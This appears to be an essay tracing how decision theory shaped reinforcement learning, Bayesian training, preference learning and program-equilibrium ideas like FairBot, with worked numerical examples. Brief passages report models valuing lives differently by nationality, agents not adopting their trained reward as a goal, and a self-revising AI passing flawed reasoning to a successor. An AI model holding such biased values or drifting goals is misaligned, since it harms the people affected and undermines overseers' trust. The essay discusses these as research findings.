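In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a general method of planning backwards. It is usually applied to Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. Pitis (2019) notes in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that Bellman's classic study of these processes arose from a problem about replacing equipment.

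Suppose a machine in good condition earns its owner 10 a day and has a one in three chance of wearing out each night. A worn machine earns 4 a day. Replacing it costs 3 and stops production for a day, after which the owner has a good machine again. Each day counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

Let V(s) be the total that the owner can expect from state s onwards under the best policy. The Bellman equation is

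V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ given s and a) × V(s′)]

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, γ is the discount factor, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The expression in brackets is an expected utility in which each outcome includes the value of the state it leads to.

In the example, a good machine is worth 70 and a worn one 60. Replacing a worn machine yields −3 + 0.9 × 70 = 60, while running it for another day first yields 4 + 0.9 × 60 = 58. Because 4 is more than −3, a greedy owner would never replace the worn machine and would get only 40 from it.

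Here expected utility theory does supply an algorithm. The owner can start with any guesses for the two values and repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the equation, which shrinks the largest error by at least a tenth each time. But the owner needs to know all the probabilities and has to go through every state, and some problems have too many states for that. Go, for example, has about 10¹⁷⁰ board positions, according to walkinglabs' *brief history* of reinforcement learning.

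### A learning rule in search of a theory

Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton published in 1988, doesn't need the probabilities. After each step, the agent adjusts its estimate for the state it has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward the agent received, s′ is the state it is in now, and α is a small step size. The expression in brackets is the difference between a later prediction of the total reward and an earlier one.

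Suppose the owner doesn't know the odds and estimates that a good machine is worth 50 and a worn one 40. If the good machine wears out tonight, the later prediction is 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate falls from 50 to 49.6. If the machine stays good, the later prediction is 55 and the estimate rises to 50.5. The later prediction averages 52, the value the Bellman equation gives for these estimates, so each adjustment is a small, noisy step of dynamic programming.

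Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, traces the rule largely to psychology rather than to Bellman's work. In the late 1970s Andrew Barto, later joined by Sutton, investigated a proposal by the physiologist Harry Klopf that individual neurons seek a kind of pleasure and avoid a kind of pain. Klopf had adapted Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which holds that animals tend to repeat responses that satisfied them in the same situation. An earlier version of the idea appeared in Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s, which adjusted its score for each board position toward its scores for later positions in the game. Sutton's method improved on Samuel's.

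In *Turing Award 2025*, Chris Watkins describes how the two lines of work met. He had read a 1983 paper by Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson about an algorithm that learned to balance a pole. The algorithm seemed unrelated to any other theory, so he searched a company library for a framework to explain it and found a 1962 book by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus. Their methods assumed that the planner knew the whole decision process, so Watkins asked what a small animal living inside the process could learn. This led to Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state. An agent using it can learn the best policy even while following another one.

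So the theory explained an algorithm that already worked, and then helped Watkins find a simpler one. It left out the control of exploration, which Watkins counts as half of the algorithm, with reinforcement learning as the other half. The objective was also less strict in practice than in the equation. Barto remarks in his handbook article *Reinforcement Learning* that it is usually more important for a system to keep improving than to reach optimal behaviour.

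### Can rewards express every goal?

An agent of this kind needs a reward at every step, so its designer has to express a goal as a sum of rewards. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out what the hypothesis requires in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022).

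One approach starts with preferences between lotteries whose prizes are histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions. If the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history has a utility. A designer could then reward each step by the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far, but calculating this reward might require remembering the whole history.

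For the reward to depend only on the latest step, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Expressed in utilities, it requires that

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

for every step t and any histories A and B, with γ(t) between 0 and 1. Putting the same step before both histories can shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it. If B is the empty history, with a utility of 0, the equation becomes

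u(t, then A) = u(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

The utility of a history is therefore a reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. Applying this to each later step makes the utility a discounted sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues prove that such rewards exist if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms.

Someone who wants dinner to be different from lunch violates the fifth axiom. They prefer curry after a pasta lunch and pasta after a curry lunch, so a reward can express what they want only if it depends on lunch as well as dinner. Designers can often solve such problems by including more of the past, such as the lunch dish, in the state.

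Pitis derives an equation like Bellman's from seven axioms. The main one is dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to rank its later plans the same way just before an action as just after it. Two utility functions that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in their zero point and unit. The value of a plan before the action must therefore be a constant, the reward, plus the plan's value afterwards multiplied by a positive discount factor.

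However, the multiple can depend on the state and the action, and can exceed 1 for a while. The axioms don't imply the fixed discount factor that reinforcement learning has traditionally used. In one of Pitis's examples, someone walks forever along one of three paths on a cliff and may jump down to a lower path but can't climb back up. Walking forever on the high path has a utility of 50, on the middle path 0, and on the low path 100. Pitis also assigns plausible utilities to some routes that jump down. Given those utilities, a fixed discount factor of 0.9 implies a utility of −30 for the high path and −20 for the middle one, which reverses their order.

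A designer can always choose rewards that make the best policy optimal under a fixed discount factor, but these rewards may rank inferior policies wrongly. This could matter a great deal if the agent never finds the best policy.

The fixed discount factor had a practical origin. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that much of the history of rewards has little to do with which goals they can express. Rewards that depend only on the latest step suit dynamic programming, so they fit easily into existing algorithms. The axioms came later, and they are mainly useful to designers for identifying goals that such rewards can't express.

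### Constraints, risk and separate drives

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, find that a reward that depends only on the latest step can't express most tasks with several objectives, most risk-sensitive tasks, or most "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

Constraints are one way an objective can violate independence. Suppose a delivery firm wants to earn as much as possible while keeping its average delay to at most 10 minutes. Route A earns 6 with a delay of 8 minutes, and route B earns 10 with a delay of 12, so the firm prefers A. Now suppose the firm runs its chosen route only half the time and otherwise makes no deliveries, with no earnings and no delay. Either route then meets the limit, and B earns more, so the firm prefers B. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example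 to argue that such an objective falls outside their definition of a goal.

In other cases, adding information to the state solves the problem. Suppose an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. It scores a policy by the average total reward minus four times the variance of the total. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.5. Choosing the opposite of the first reward gives a total of exactly 1 every time, for a score of 1. The best policy depends on the first reward, so the state has to include it.

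*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises a deeper objection, that a reward function cannot represent incomparable goals. A person with no settled view on how to trade justice against mercy violates the completeness axiom, and extra memory does not fix this.

Biologists have other doubts, because animals have separate drives, such as those for food and warmth, each with its own target. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that a fixed formula could combine several drives into one number, but argues that some drives set minimum requirements, which maximising expected reward can't capture. It also cites evidence that individual dopamine neurons respond to prediction errors about different features instead of all broadcasting the same signal.

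Despite these objections, a designer can still use a reward when the task suits it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives efficient algorithms that determine whether a reward can express a given task and, if so, construct one. These algorithms are useful in practice, provided the designer can already describe the acceptable behaviour and knows the environment.

### Gradient descent as Bayesian learning

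Reinforcement learning's objective comes from the maximising tradition. Bayes' rule, which is rational choice theory's account of how beliefs should change, has less directly influenced the algorithms that train neural networks. These algorithms calculate how a small change in each of a network's parameters, θ, would affect the loss, ℓ(θ), then move the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

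In *The Bayesian Learning Rule*, which first appeared in 2021, Mohammad Emtiyaz Khan and Håvard Rue show that many such algorithms are special cases of one rule. Instead of a single setting of the parameters, the learner has a probability distribution q over possible settings. It tries to minimise

(average of ℓ(θ) under q) − (entropy of q)

Entropy measures how spread out q is, so the learner minimizes its loss plus a penalty for being too certain. If ℓ measures how badly θ fits the data and the prior, and q can take any shape, the best q is exactly the distribution that Bayes' rule gives. Khan and Rue restrict q to a convenient family and improve it in small steps, using a version of the gradient that accounts for how much each step changes the distribution.

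Different families for q lead to different algorithms. Suppose there is one parameter, the loss is 2(θ − 3)², and q is a bell curve centred on 0 with a variance of 1. The slope of the loss at 0 is −12. If only the centre can move, a step size of 0.1 moves it to 1.2, which is an ordinary step of gradient descent. If the width can change too, the rule also uses the curvature of the loss, which is 4. With a step size of 1, the rule is then Newton's method, which dates from the seventeenth century, and it moves the centre to 12 / 4 = 3, the exact minimum.

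Khan and Rue also derive close relatives of RMSprop and Adam, two optimisers widely used to train neural networks. These derivations need more approximations, including estimating curvature from squared gradients. This part can fairly be called redescription, because the inventors of RMSprop and Adam didn't need the rule. Someone who already knows the desired result can also choose approximations that lead to it.

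But the approach has also produced new algorithms. In 2024 Yuesong Shen and colleagues, including Khan, tested one called IVON. It matched or outperformed Adam when training networks such as GPT-2, with nearly the same amount of computation, and gave better estimates of uncertainty. This is better evidence that the theory guided the design, because IVON learns the width of the distribution as well as its centre, and an engineer looking only for the best setting would have had little reason to do that. The rule still takes the loss as given, so it doesn't provide a reason to choose one objective over another.

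### Agents that learn to behave like Bayesians

A network can also learn to use Bayes' rule without being programmed to. Suppose a network with memory is trained to predict coin tosses, using thousands of coins whose chances of heads are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. When a coin lands heads on exactly two of its first three tosses, the fourth toss is heads 60% of the time. A network that predicts 60% has an average loss of 0.673, measured by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the result. If it predicted 67%, the frequency of heads in the first three tosses, its loss would be 0.683. Training that reduces the loss therefore pushes the network towards 60%, the Bayesian answer.

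In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues at DeepMind trained recurrent neural networks on prediction and bandit problems simple enough that they could calculate the Bayes-optimal behaviour. The trained agents behaved almost identically to the optimal ones. The researchers also compared the internal workings of the two kinds of agent and found that each could approximately simulate the other, which suggests that the networks tracked much the same information as a Bayesian would.

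In these experiments, the theory supplied the benchmark, and ordinary gradient steps trained the agents. The Bayesian benchmark's prior came from the mixture of training tasks. An agent trained on coins with evenly spread biases would therefore predict poorly if most coins in use were nearly fair, and its designer would have to know about the mismatch to correct it.

Language models train on a much less orderly mixture of tasks, and they approximate Bayesian inference less reliably. In 2025 Linlu Qiu and colleagues asked models to recommend flights to a user over several rounds and to infer the user's preferences from each choice. The models improved much less from round to round than a Bayesian learner would.

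Qiu and colleagues then trained models to imitate a Bayesian program's recommendations, including its wrong guesses in the early rounds. This worked better than training them on the user's actual choices, and the improvement carried over to hotels and online shopping. The study therefore used the theory both to evaluate the models and to generate their training examples.

### Predicting text and then earning rewards

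Language models are a hard case because their training has two different stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text by minimising its average "surprise" at human writing. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses this term for the negative logarithm of a probability. The average is the sum of an unavoidable part, which reflects how unpredictable human writing is, and a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

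A decision theorist can describe pretraining as maximising expected utility, where utility is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the next piece of text. But this utility belongs to the training process, and a model's skill at predicting an angry letter doesn't imply that it wants anyone to be angry.

Later training often uses human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to give each answer a score r. The usual assumption is that people prefer answer y to answer z with probability

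1 / (1 + exp(r(z) − r(y)))

so that a lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 points an 88% chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies this as a binary logit model, which economists use to estimate utilities from choices. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores, subject to a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. This is the same objective as Ortega and colleagues' compromise between utility and deliberation, with the earlier model as the default.

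The solution to that objective has led to a new algorithm, direct preference optimisation. As before, log(P(y) / Q(y)) equals βr(y) plus a constant, where Q is the default probability of an answer and P is its new one. A designer can therefore calculate the scores from the model's probabilities without training a reward model. Suppose β is 1, and training has doubled the probability of answer y and halved that of answer z. The implied probability that people prefer y to z is then 4/5. The algorithm adjusts the model until such implied probabilities fit the comparisons. This is one of the clearest cases of the theory supplying an algorithm, because the method uses the formula directly.

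The method also inherits the theory's assumptions. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes, a single score can express only transitive preferences. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best-fitting reward model gives all three the same score, which implies raters are evenly split on every pair. The survey adds that the scores can act as a hidden rule for weighing different people's interests, and that raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts such aggregated preferences with the clearly defined goals for which engineers developed these methods.

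Even a perfect reward model wouldn't determine the trained system's goal. Levine points out that an agent trained to maximise a reward often doesn't adopt that reward as its goal, especially in circumstances that differ from its training.

### Do language models have utility functions?

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure language models' actual preferences in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They described many possible outcomes to each model and repeatedly asked which of two it would prefer. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for some randomness in the answers.

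A utility function fitted the choices of larger models better. If a model chose at random, a quarter of sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, in which it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, the figure was below 1%. As models grew, the utilities of lotteries also came closer to the average utilities of their prizes. Some results were disturbing, such as models placing different values on the lives of people from different countries.

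Levine gives a reason to expect such consistency. Someone with cyclical preferences might pay a little to exchange A for C, C for B, and B for A, and end up with A again but less money. Competition may therefore favour agents that act as if they maximised something. The argument is weaker when consistency takes a lot of computation, as Camara's investor illustrates.

The measurements have serious limitations. The model had to choose one of two outcomes and couldn't answer that they were incomparable, so the experiment assumed completeness instead of testing it. The experimenters presented each pair in both orders to correct for any bias towards the first option. But a model that always picked the first option would then look perfectly indifferent between the outcomes, even though its choices depended only on their order.

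Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that models' expressed cultural preferences changed considerably with the format of the question. They warned that narrow experiments can give an incomplete picture of a model's values. This counts against inferring a detailed table of values from a model's answers, though it doesn't explain why larger models are more consistent within one format.

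A more important gap is between a model's answers and its actions. A model is trained on many human opinions about which outcomes are better, and could reproduce them consistently without acting on them. A better test would use the fitted utilities to predict the model's choices in long tasks with real consequences, and compare their accuracy with that of predictions from a simple description of its training.

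Expected utility can sometimes help researchers measure an agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments, and we know that it wants to cure the patient. We tell it the probability that the patient has a certain gene, and gradually raise this probability. If the agent switches treatments at 50%, it must expect the two to work equally well at that point, which gives us an equation for its beliefs about them. Levine reports a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that generalises this method. If an agent does well enough under a wide enough range of changes to its environment, we can infer an approximate causal model of that environment from its choices. We need to know the agent's utility function to do this, because without further assumptions the same behaviour can fit many combinations of beliefs and goals.

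### Maximisers and predictors

Levine contrasts this picture of agents as utility maximisers with one from neuroscience, in which agents are active predictors. An active predictor's goal is a probability distribution over what it would like to observe. For example, an animal whose distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and seeks warmth. If g(x) is the probability of observation x under this distribution, minimising surprise is the same as maximising expected utility, where the utility of x is log g(x).

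The predictor also directly values observations that reduce its uncertainty. A utility maximiser values information only because it improves later decisions, and must plan ahead to calculate the improvement. Rewarding information only one step ahead takes much less computation. This could be a useful shortcut in a bandit problem, but it can also waste effort, just as choosing the most informative computation can.

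So the two pictures differ more in how they deal with limited computation than in which goals they can represent. Pretraining looks more like the predictor picture and reinforcement learning more like the maximiser picture, but a language model trained with both may not fit either closely.

### A theory of rationality for machines

Benjamin Recht, who works on the foundations of machine learning, thinks the influence also ran in the other direction. Recht's book *The Irrational Decision* (2026) describes how a theory that mathematicians developed for machines became a standard for people. According to an abstract for one of Recht's talks (UChicago CS, 2026), mathematicians and engineers in the 1940s wanted machines that could make critical decisions under uncertainty. Within a decade they had developed game theory, linear programming and early neural networks, and these tools changed how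 economists and policymakers judged human decisions. According to the publisher's description of the book (Ingram Academic, 2026), the resulting view was that every decision is a statistical question of risk.

Recht argues that the tools work well when the rules are clear and the goals measurable, but can give absurd results otherwise. Reboot's *How We Became (Ir)rational* describes an early search for the cheapest adequate diet, which found that an American could live on flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and navy beans for less than $40 a year. The mathematics was fine, but the objective took no account of what people like about food. According to Bultheel's (2026) review of *The Irrational Decision*, Recht concludes that automation has limits where people can't agree on a single goal or can't quantify it.

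In a response titled *The Irrational Decision by Recht*, Cho, another machine-learning researcher, adds that a decision that is best on average may not be best for a particular person. Cho also says that people often optimise a poor substitute for what they care about and then forget it is a substitute.

Kun (2026) largely agrees with these warnings but doubts that they have much to do with computers. The book's targets include behavioural economics and medical statistics, where people could have made the same mistakes with pencil and paper. Kun also offers a counterexample to the idea that clear objectives make optimisation easy. Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, have measurable goals such as speed and memory use. But searching for the best translation would take too long, so engineers rely mostly on heuristics.

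The economist Wim Naudé drew a stronger conclusion about machines in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2023), arguing that AI systems based on expected utility can handle only small worlds in Savage's sense, so worries about their goals are less urgent. This now looks mistaken. According to Levine, AI agents browse the web, write and run code, and carry out complex projects, and in May 2026 they could complete about half of software tasks that would take a skilled person sixteen hours. Predicting text is a narrow, measurable objective, as Recht's conditions require, but the abilities it produces aren't limited to narrow settings.

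Naudé also describes a use of economics in recommender systems. These systems predict what a customer will choose, but they often ignore how one purchase changes the value of another. Someone who has just bought a phone may want a case for it but probably doesn't want a second phone. When Porter Jenkins and colleagues built utility functions from economics into a recommender system, its predictions improved.

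### What more data can't settle

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) think AI researchers should use decision theory more systematically. They favour statistical decision theory, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. In this theory, a decision maker lists the possible states of the world and the value of each action in each state, discards dominated actions, and then has to choose among the rest.

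Dominitz and Manski's main example is missing data. Suppose 67% of people answer a survey, and 60% of those support a policy. Total support could be anywhere from about 40%, if nobody else supports it, to about 73%, if everybody else does. A larger survey with the same response rate won't narrow this range. Researchers often assume that those who didn't answer are like those who did, and report 60%. Dominitz and Manski call this "incredible certitude", because nothing in the survey supports the assumption.

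Suppose a government that adopts the policy gains one unit for every percentage point of support above 50 and loses one for every point below. It could lose as much as 10 or gain as much as 23. A government that looks only at the worst case would do nothing. One that wants to minimise its largest possible regret would adopt the policy, because its regret could reach 23 if it did nothing but only 10 if it adopted. An expected utility maximiser needs a probability for each level of support, which the survey can't provide. Dominitz and Manski hold that no method is best in every state, so a method can at most be reasonable.

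They see no sign that machine learning will outperform people at such problems. Their argument does show that no amount of computation can recover an answer the data don't contain. But a machine might still do better than people by finding other data, such as administrative records, or by reporting the range of possible answers more accurately.

### Do designers need academic decision theory?

Philosophers disagree about expected utility, mostly over cases in which someone has predicted or copied the agent's decision. Some AI safety researchers have developed new decision theories for these cases, but some academic philosophers doubt that anyone has stated the theories precisely enough to assess.

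Programs that can read each other's code make such cases more realistic. Suppose two programs play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects. Since the other program's code is already fixed, defecting seems better whatever that program does. Two programs that reason this way both defect and get 1 each.

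A designer can do better with a program that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Two copies of it get 3 each, and it never cooperates with a program that defects. But it also defects against a program that differs from it only in formatting. Levine describes a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

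When two FairBots meet, each one's choice seems to depend on first proving what the other will do. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb resolves this circularity. It implies that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate", it can also prove that both cooperate. The quoted statement is easy to prove, because each FairBot would find such a proof and act on it. A proof that both cooperate therefore exists, and the two programs find it and cooperate.

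Philosophers usually propose causal decision theory as a standard, not as a decision procedure, so a designer does not have to reject it to build a FairBot. Building a FairBot is itself an act, and if other programs will read its code, building it may have better effects than building a program that always defects. On this view, the designer can ignore much of the academic dispute, since the rival theories often recommend building similar machines.

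An AI system that writes another program, or revises its own code, faces the same problem as its designer, because it has to decide how the new program should choose. If it relies on a flawed account of rational choice, it could pass the flaw on. For example, a system that considers only future effects may write a successor that cooperates with programs that will read the new code, but defects against a copy of the original system that made its prediction before the revision.
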